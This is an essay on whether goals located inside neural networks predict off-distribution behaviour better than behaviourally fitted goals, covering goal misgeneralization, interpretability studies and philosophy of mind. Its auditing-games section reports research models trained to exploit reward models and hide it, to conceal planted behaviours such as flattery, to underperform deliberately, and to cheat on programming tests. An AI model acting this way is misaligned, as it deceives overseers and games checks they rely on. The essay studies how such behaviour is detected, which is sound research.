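The main practical reason to look for a causally operative objective inside a network is that it might predict the network's behaviour off-distribution, in situations unlike those in training, better than an objective fitted to its behaviour would. So far the evidence for this is indirect.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument has five premises:

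1. Several objectives fit the network's behaviour in familiar situations but call for different actions in new ones.
2. The network represents one of these objectives and uses it to choose actions.
3. Researchers can tell which one it is by studying the network in familiar situations.
4. In the new situations, the network uses the representation in the same way, and no other influence takes over.
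5. The network is still able to achieve the objective there, or at least to pursue it competently.

If all five hold, an observer who has only the behaviour must guess between the objectives that fit it, and finding the network's own objective removes the need to guess.

Identifying the right objective from familiar situations is hard. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, every door is red, so a hidden unit that responds to doors could represent doors or redness. Researchers could show the network a blue door and see whether the unit responds, but an observer without access to the unit could also show the network a blue door and see where the network goes. Knowing the inner goal therefore helps most in situations that nobody can try out beforehand, because they are too rare or too dangerous, or because a model would detect that the trial was a test.

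Predictions based on a correctly identified goal can still be wrong. The network may read its goal representation differently in a new context, or a second goal may determine its behaviour, as when the maze network heads for the corner instead of the cheese. The network may also be unable to achieve its goal in the new situation. Suppose the lamp track is extended to ten cells, but the planner's hidden unit can't hold a number above 4. If the agent is in cell 6 and the lamp is in cell 8, the unit holds 4, and the agent moves away from the lamp to cell 4. "It is trying to reach the lamp" described the planner well on the short track but gives the wrong prediction here.

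### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) showed that the ambiguity in the first premise occurs in trained agents. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same moves. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

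In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues something other than the training reward. An agent that gets stuck or runs into an enemy has a failure of ability instead. The two failures have been separated formally using the comparison of agents and devices by Orseau and colleagues. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position took 14.1 nats to describe as an agent and 30 as a device, while a policy that had memorised one path took 72 and 69 nats respectively. The method can therefore recognise a misplaced goal from behaviour, but only after someone has observed the agent in the new environment.

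It is hard to predict which objective an agent will pursue. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although its behaviour in training had given just as much reason to expect it to choose the line.

Facts about the training levels can help predict how an agent will behave in new ones. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour when the coin was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning on the test levels, without any reward information, generalized correctly. An assessment of that agent's goal at the end of its original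 training might no longer have been accurate after this further learning.

A plausible candidate for a network's goal, found in its internals, can mislead researchers about how the network will behave. Langosco and colleagues examined the value estimates of the critic in an actor-critic CoinRun agent. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The position just in front of the end wall had the highest value. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent pursuing what the critic valued should have stopped at the wall, but this agent went straight through and continued right all 114 times it reached the wall. The goal "move right", which was fitted to behaviour, predicted this correctly, while the critic's value estimates did not. This result doesn't count against causally operative objectives, because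 the critic doesn't choose the agent's moves at run time.

### What behaviour alone can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can conclude with certainty about an agent's choices in a new environment. They make strong assumptions in the observer's favour:

- The agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
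- The agent's model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment.
- The observer knows those effects too, and can see the utility that results.

The observer therefore knows the agent's goal but not what the agent believes would happen if the environment changed. The observer can rule out an action only if some other action would be better under every causal model that fits the data.

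In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure, and among them A helps half and B helps all. Across all patients, A helps 40% and B helps 60%, so the AI chooses B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is good. Hidden factors may affect both blood pressure and recovery, so these patients may not respond like the first 40%.

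| Treatment | Helped among the 40% | Helped among the other 60% | Possible success rate with the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half | Unknown | 20% to 80% |
| B | All | Unknown | 40% to 100% |

In the worst case for B, B helps 40% of patients and A helps 80%, a difference of −0.4. In the worst case for A, A helps 20% and B helps 100%, a difference of −0.8. The AI might hold a model that favours either treatment, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

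When the AI has no other information about the patient, the general condition for ruling out action *d*′ in favour of action *d* is

*P*(*z* | *d*) · E[*Y* | *z*, *d*] − ( *P*(*z* | *d*′) · E[*Y* | *z*, *d*′] + 1 − *P*(*z* | *d*′) ) > 0

where *Y* is the utility, between 0 and 1, and *z* is the condition that the change imposes on everyone. The first term is the lowest utility that *d* could have after the change, and the expression in brackets is the highest that *d*′ could have. The difference is more likely to be positive if *z* was already common in training. If 90% of the patients had had good blood pressure, with the same results among them, B would help at least 90% and A at most 55%. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose B.

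Bellot and colleagues also prove that data from several environments can narrow the bounds. But if the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

They then drop the assumption that the agent's goal is the observed utility. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where a patient is healthy by that measure. The worst cases become −0.64 for B and −0.82 for A. If nothing is known about how the two measures are related, both worst cases fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the agent's observed behaviour gives no information about what it will do.

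These bounds concern certainty, so they don't show that predictions from behaviour are usually wrong. Someone who expected the AI to keep choosing B might well be right. The bounds also don't show that internal evidence would allow better predictions. In the original example, the observer knows the AI's goal exactly but still can't predict its choice, because the AI's beliefs are unknown. To improve on predictions from behaviour in that case, researchers would have to find the AI's model of how blood pressure affects recovery.

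### Internal evidence that predicted new behaviour

Two experiments have used internal evidence to predict behaviour outside the training distribution, although neither looked for goals. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. A network could do this by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that they were properly nested. Every training string passed both tests or failed both, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. When tested on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but incorrect nesting, some networks accepted them and others rejected them.

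The researchers looked for the difference in the networks' *attention heads*, the parts that determine how much weight to give each position in the input. In some networks, a head separated the positions in ordinary strings where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Among networks with two or three layers, those with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. The networks' answers on ordinary strings could hardly have revealed this, because almost all those answers were correct.

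But the heads that predicted the rule did not always help the network apply it. The researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, which removes any such pattern. Networks with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule to the new strings, as expected. Networks with the other, much more common type became better at it. These heads indicated that the network had learned about nesting, even though they interfered with applying the rule to the new strings. As with the preference vector in Qwen, the heads' ability to predict the behaviour did not prove that they helped cause it.

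The networks also show how the fourth premise can fail. On the new strings, a quarter of the more common heads switched from attending to one set of positions to attending to the other. Some single-layer networks classified the new strings only by their first bracket, a shortcut that would have failed on half of the incorrect training strings. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned the shortcut early in training and later suppressed it, but only on familiar inputs. Evening out the attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were only weakly correlated. The effect of an intervention on familiar inputs may therefore be weak evidence of what a part of the network does on other inputs.

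*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found stronger support for causal evidence. The researchers predicted whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer questions correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier work had located the variables the model uses for this, so the researchers could transfer a variable's activations from a new question to a familiar one. If the model then gave the answer to the familiar question that the transferred variable implied, they predicted that it would answer the new question correctly.

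They compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe on the last word-piece of the prompt, chosen without regard to its causal role. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar price format | Changed currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
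| Probe on the last word-piece | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Transferred causal variable | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was best on familiar questions but lost most of its predictive value when the format changed. The causal method did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried across five tasks. Its advantage was smaller where they knew only part of the mechanism, and some variables that passed intervention tests almost perfectly were still weak predictors. The method predicts whether a known procedure will keep working, which bears mainly on the premise about ability. To predict which of two goals a model will pursue, researchers would have to find a variable that distinguishes those goals.

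### Auditing games

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to directly comparing internal and behavioural evidence about a goal. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams who did not know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts.

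This result is evidence that greater access helps, but not that access to the network's internals does. The successful teams could also search the training data for clues and question the model, so internal analysis may not have been why they succeeded. Only one team was in the restricted condition, so its failure might also have come from its own choices. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a second game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

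Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which succeeded if any guess was right.

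| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI writes varied prompts, and the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were behavioural, although they needed a second model to operate them well. Internal tools helped somewhat with some models. Five of them raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly less successful than chat alone.

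Part of the problem was how the investigator used its evidence. In the case of a model that cheated on programming tests, one internal tool revealed features for the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a useful clue, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might get more from the same tool. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention work by Minder and colleagues (2025), in which an AI agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

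These games don't test the claim about prediction, because investigators are scored on recognising something the researchers planted. An investigator who correctly reports that a model favours Russia in policy discussions has not predicted what it will do when it manages a budget or writes code for a ministry. It might pursue Russia's interests there too, or it might only have learned to slant its answers on policy. Someone could also predict such behaviour accurately from similar cases without naming an objective. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

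### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have compared how well a goal found inside a network and a goal fitted to its behaviour predict what the network does in the same new situations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of generalization as a significant challenge for interpretability.

A fair test could start with a few hundred networks trained on games like CoinRun, where at least two objectives fit the training levels. The networks would have to behave differently from one another when those objectives conflict, which may require varying the random seed or the mix of levels. Two teams would get the same networks and the same number of runs on familiar levels. One team would see only observations and actions, while the other could also read and edit activations. Each edited run should count towards the second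 team's total, because it shows that team an extra response from the network.

The behavioural team should have a strong method. For instance, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a model to infer simulated pedestrians' beliefs and desires from their routes and predict their destinations, reserving some combinations of beliefs for testing. It predicted about as well as a similar model that did not have to use explicit beliefs and desires. The contest should therefore also include a predictor that names no goal. Otherwise the internal team could win because it has extra data about activations, as with the attention heads, and not because it has found a goal.

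Each team would have to commit to a probability for every possible destination before anyone runs the networks on the new levels. Both teams should use the same planning program to turn their proposed goals into predictions, so that neither wins by having a better planner. A third party should choose the levels, including some on which the networks might lose their ability to play.

The score could be −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a team gave to what the network actually did, so lower is better. Suppose the behavioural team can't tell whether a network will go to the coin or the end of the level, and gives each a probability of ½. It scores 0.69 either way. If the internal team gives the end a probability of 0.9, it scores 0.11 if the network goes there and 2.30 if it goes to the coin. A team that always gives its preferred outcome a probability of 0.9 has to be right about 73% of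 the time to match the behavioural team's score.

When testing how well a goal attributed to a network predicts its behaviour, the number of networks tested matters more than the number of levels. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin on one level will probably do so on most others, so a thousand correct predictions about one network might reflect a single lucky guess about its goal.

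## Views on which the distinction collapses

If having a goal is just behaving in a way that the goal explains well, no goal can be merely descriptive. A network would have any goal that explained its behaviour well enough, whatever its internal workings. *Interpretationism*, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be well interpreted as having them, comes close to implying this.

### Dennett and Davidson

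Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Donald Davidson reached a similar view by thinking about language. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and can observe only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings. She can't work out what the sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or what the speaker believes without knowing what the sentences mean, so she has to settle both at once. She starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Davidson claimed that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about the speaker's meanings and beliefs is all there is to learn about them.

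Interpretationists don't accept every goal that fits a system's behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say roughly that a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it is sufficiently simple compared with the alternatives and predicts accurately in enough counterfactual circumstances. Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and better predicts what the apple would do in other circumstances. When a person buys coffee, an explanation based on their cells would be far more complex than one based on their wanting coffee, without enough extra accuracy to make up for it. The testing environments that McGregor and colleagues construct would fail this standard, because writing one down requires the whole policy.

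### The argument for collapse

The argument that the two kinds of objective are really one has three premises:

1. We attribute goals to a system in order to explain and predict its behaviour.
2. If two systems would do the same thing in every situation, any given goal explains and predicts the behaviour of both equally well.
3. An attribution that serves this purpose equally well for two systems can't be true of one and false of the other.

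The planner and the lookup network behave identically in each of the 25 situations on the lamp track, so on this argument they have the same goals, and no further fact could make "reach the lamp" causally operative in one and merely descriptive in the other.

The first premise leaves out some of our reasons for asking about a network's desires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that whether something can be harmed may depend on whether it has desires that can be satisfied. Someone who asks about a network's desires to find out whether it can be harmed isn't trying to predict anything.

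The second premise is true of prediction but only partly true of explanation. "It stepped right because the lamp was on its right" is correct for both networks, since both would have stepped left if the lamp had been on the left. An interpretationist can say that this is all we mean when we explain an action by a goal. But someone might also ask how each network gets all 25 situations right. The planner does it with a single subtraction, while the lookup network uses 25 stored actions, and only its training history explains why those actions agree with one another.

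Fodor rejected the third premise because he thought beliefs and desires are inner states with causal powers. Davidson's own work also creates a difficulty for the premise. In a 1963 paper, he argued that reasons are causes, partly because a person can have two good reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. One can therefore hold that interpretation settles which goals a system has, and still ask which of them produced a particular action. Rajcic and Søgaard cite the 1963 paper as a source for the mechanistic approach to goals.

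### Block's table and Peacocke's Martian

The conversation machine that Ned Block described in 1981 is the best-known counterexample to behavioural accounts of the mind. Its programmers store every sensible conversation that would fit into a fixed time, such as an hour. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could talk as sensibly as a person, but Block concluded that the only intelligence on display was the programmers'. If the machine begged to be left switched on, we could likewise say that the desire was not its own.

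In Christopher Peacocke's 1983 example, a computer on Mars controls a human-looking body by radio. The computer stores a vast but finite list of instructions for what the body should do, given its past and what its senses now receive. The body does what a person would do in any circumstances, but Peacocke denied that it has beliefs or desires. The radio link can't be the reason, because in a story by Dennett, his own brain controls his body by radio from a vat, and the character plainly has beliefs and desires. Peacocke's example, like Block's, depends on the stored list.

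One reply is that no such list could exist. If a person has 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 20 turns, their side of the conversation has 10⁶⁰ possible versions. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a list that used one atom per entry would need the atoms of about ten billion Earths.

This reply fails to defend interpretationism as a claim about what it is to have a goal, because even a machine that nobody could build can be a counterexample to a definition. The lookup network also shows that small tables are possible. But an interpretationist could answer that attributing a goal to the lookup network saves less than 40 bits, so not much depends on whether the attribution is literally true. Attributing a goal saves a great deal only when the table is too big to build.

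Interpretationists can also argue that the intuition is about design. People who hear about Block's machine know that somebody planned every answer, and they credit the planner, much as they credit a recorded message to whoever recorded it. If lightning had written the same table, there would be nobody else to credit. A trained lookup network falls between these cases, because nobody chose its stored actions but a reward for reaching the lamp shaped them. This weakens Block's verdict that the intelligence belongs to someone else, but at run time the table still only looks up an answer, without computing anything about the lamp.

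*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the philosopher William Child's distinction between *pure* interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, and *supplemented* interpretationism, which adds background conditions. An interpretationist could compromise by adding the condition that the behaviour must not come from a lookup table. That would exclude Block's machine and probably Peacocke's body, but it would also concede the critics' point that something besides behaviour matters.

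A better argument for interpretationism is that goals are *multiply realizable*, meaning that very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. A mouse, a robot and a wasp can all look for food while having little in common internally, so their behaviour seems to be what unites them. But this doesn't follow, because a requirement on inner organisation can be multiply realizable too. "Stores the target's location and uses it to choose a move" could be true of nerve cells, silicon chips or clockwork, and it is still false of the lookup network. Researchers use this idea in causal abstraction when they test whether different networks implement the same causal model.

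### Dennett's middle position

Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" that a pattern in behaviour can be real even if no inner item matches it. He didn't think that goals are fictions, or that any interpretation is as good as another. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Taking a chair apart wouldn't reveal its centre of gravity, but the centre has a definite location, which helps predict when the chair will tip over.

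Dennett didn't dismiss inner representations either. In "True Believers" (1981) he argued that we shouldn't wait to find representations inside a system before attributing beliefs to it. We first discover that the intentional stance works, and then try to interpret some of the system's inner states as representations because of their role in regulating its behaviour.

On this view, the lookup network and the planner both have the goal of reaching the lamp, if such simple systems have goals at all. But only the planner has a unit that regulates its movements by storing the lamp's position, so the two kinds of objective remain distinct. Dennett would deny only that finding this unit shows that the planner *really* had the goal and the lookup network did not. His dispute with Fodor is then partly about what should be called a "desire", and someone who wants to know how to change a network's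 behaviour does not need to settle that question.

The comparison with centres of gravity also suggests why what happens inside the network still matters. We can move a chair's centre of gravity only by moving some of its mass. Likewise, we can change a behavioural pattern only by changing whatever produces it, which may be one unit or 25.

### Damage, editing and retraining

Two networks that respond identically to every input can respond differently to damage. Suppose a fault makes one hidden unit always output zero. If that unit stores the lamp's position in the planner, the agent heads for cell 0, just as it would if an engineer had held the unit at zero. If the unit is in the lookup network, the agent stands still in one of the 25 situations, where it may have needed to move, and behaves as before in the other 24.

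An observer could also predict all of the planner's mistakes by supposing that the agent still wants to reach the lamp but thinks it is in cell 0. The intentional stance therefore still works after the damage, with one false belief added. For the lookup network, the supposition that it wants to reach the lamp still predicts 24 moves, but the observer has to note the remaining one as an exception.

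Editing and retraining separate the two networks in similar ways, since one change to the planner can alter its moves in many situations. An interpretationist might reply that these differences are dispositions too. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a network can likewise be disposed to go to cell 0 if someone silences a certain unit. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, seems to have had a broad view of what attributions are for. In a 1979 passage that Lederman and Mahowald quote, he says that attributing beliefs or wants to a machine is useful when it helps us understand its structure, predict its behaviour, or work out how to repair or improve it.

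If an interpretationist counts how a network would behave after damage or retraining among its dispositions, the two lamp networks have different dispositions, and the collapse argument doesn't apply to them. If the interpretationist counts only responses to ordinary inputs, the argument applies, but this restriction needs a defence. One possible defence is that damaging or retraining a network produces a new system, whose goals are a separate question. That is plausible if someone replaces all the weights, but less so for a small fault, since we don't usually think that a person who loses part of their sight has become someone else.

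Counting every response to every internal change would distinguish goals too finely. Two planners that store the lamp's position in different units respond differently when unit 3 is deleted, but that is no reason to attribute different goals to them. The interpretationist needs to select which changes to count, and a natural choice is those whose effects the attributed beliefs and goals predict. This criterion is very similar to the test for a causally operative objective.

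### Desires in language models

Interpretationism makes it fairly easy for a language model to have desires. Lederman and Mahowald discuss a model that, when asked for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, writes about a "Marion Starlight" who is recognisably Robespierre. If we suppose that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre, we can predict how it will answer further questions about Starlight. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, though they don't argue that interpretationism is true. The example is much better evidence of a brief intention about a word than of a lasting goal.

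Lasting goals are harder to find because a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation might be a separate agent, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behavior. In that case, the model may often say things it does not believe.

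Goldstein also defends the first idea with Harvey Lederman. In a comment on the Substack blog pauldfr, he writes that looking for one set of beliefs and desires for a whole model is misguided, because roughly every conversation is its own agent. This fits how easily prompts give models new personas. But an auditor still needs to know which desires the agent in the next conversation will have, and that depends on the weights, which all the conversations share. Gilg and colleagues found that one preference vector could steer all six of their prompted personas, so the agents in different conversations may have different desires and still choose by partly the same mechanism.

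On the representationalist view, which Fodor and Dretske held, a model must have inner states that represent things and play the right causal role to have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a strong case that models have such representations. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers used probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. They can also edit the activations to check whether the model uses this representation of the board to choose its moves.

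However, an internal board is closer to a belief than to a desire. To assess whether models have desires, Goldstein and Levinstein look at whether they act in a stable, goal-directed way. They cite a study of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the other role, while ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same. Goldstein and Levinstein call such results suggestive and the overall evidence inconclusive. They expect representationalists to settle the question more easily than interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but much less behavioural evidence than they have about people.

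Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that access to a network's internals will be enough. In *acceptance*, for example, someone treats a claim as true for a practical purpose without believing it, as a lawyer may do with a client's story. A probe could find the same "true" signal for acceptance and belief. To tell them apart, we have to see whether the claim keeps its role when the stakes or the context change. Friedman and Duede expect similar difficulties with desire. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use a list of desire's typical features that includes acting to bring something about, attending to information about it and believing that it is good.

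This is a good objection to relying on one probe in one setting, but researchers can study the activations while varying the context. Interchange interventions, for instance, already combine internal and behavioural evidence.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious use of internal access in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A *thought-logging* system would use the facts about an AI system's algorithm, and perhaps its environment, to produce a running list of its beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. An extension, *mechanism logging*, would also record which internal mechanisms are responsible for each attitude, where possible. For the lamp track, an interpretationist's thought log might list a desire to reach the lamp for both networks, but their mechanism logs would differ. Nobody has such a system even for people, whose thoughts we infer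 largely from behaviour.

Both philosophical views give the same answer for some *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with stored memories and plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated town in which one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. The goal explains this behaviour well, which satisfies the interpretationist. The goal was also an English sentence in the agent's files, which the program gave to the model when making plans, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it meets Fodor's conditions too.

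One could easily test the sentence's causal role by deleting it and seeing whether the invitations stopped. But the file might not contain all of the agent's goals, because the language model that reads it may have preferences of its own, such as a tendency to be agreeable, that could also affect the party.

### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

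One argument that the distinction collapses is that goals are hard to specify. It may be unclear whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it would settle for cream cheese or for cheese it could eat only later, and whether legally owning cheese would count as obtaining it. An experimenter could answer most of these questions by offering the mouse the alternatives. The question about ownership probably has no answer, because nothing in the mouse's behaviour or brain bears on it. But a goal can be vague in some cases and still be clear enough to distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants water.

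Measures of goal-directedness depend on the observer's choices, but once those choices are specified, the result is not a matter of opinion. The maximum entropy score of MacDermott and colleagues requires a utility function and a causal model of the environment, and two observers who agree on these and on the mouse's policy will calculate the same score. Speed is similar, since a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score doesn't identify *the* goal of the mouse, but that is a narrower claim than saying that nothing about its goals is objective.

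They also argue that the measurements become intractable when agents influence one another. In their example, two mice decide simultaneously, and each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Drawing an arrow from each decision to the other creates a loop, which standard causal models don't allow. But neither mouse can respond to a choice that the other is still making. If they respond to each other's earlier moves, the arrows run forward in time and there is no loop. Predicting what two perfectly strategic mice would do can still be very hard. To measure one trained network, though, we could keep the other agents' policies fixed and treat them as part of its environment. The result would depend on those policies and might not hold with others.

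Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest point is that a goal may depend partly on the environment. Their examples are a mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut who is travelling to the Evening Star and therefore to Venus, whether or not she knows it. Dennett made a similar point that nothing inside a simple thermostat makes it about room temperature, since with different attachments the same mechanism could regulate the amount of water in a tank.

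This is true of the planner as well. If an engineer connects its input to a sensor that detects a charging point instead of the lamp, the agent will go to the charging point. Its weights haven't changed, but "reach the lamp" no longer describes what it does. Nobody could tell from the weights alone which goal it was pursuing, so a search confined to a network's internals isn't guaranteed to identify its goal. Chalmers's proposal allows for this because facts about the environment can count as input.

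However, the planner still stores a location and uses it to choose its moves, whichever sensor supplies the location. The lookup network, connected to the same sensor, still has 25 separate responses. A network's internal organisation determines whether it stores a target at all, although the environment helps determine what that target represents. The distinction between descriptive and causally operative objectives requires only that the presence of a stored target be a fact about the network.

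Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulating many interacting agents and observing features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, instead of trying to detect goals. They accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them, and they admit that simulations may become outdated as people use AI agents in new ways. Simulation is a sensible way to find out what a system does around others, but it would produce identical records for the planner and the lookup network on a five-cell track if their weights were left unchanged, however many other agents took part.
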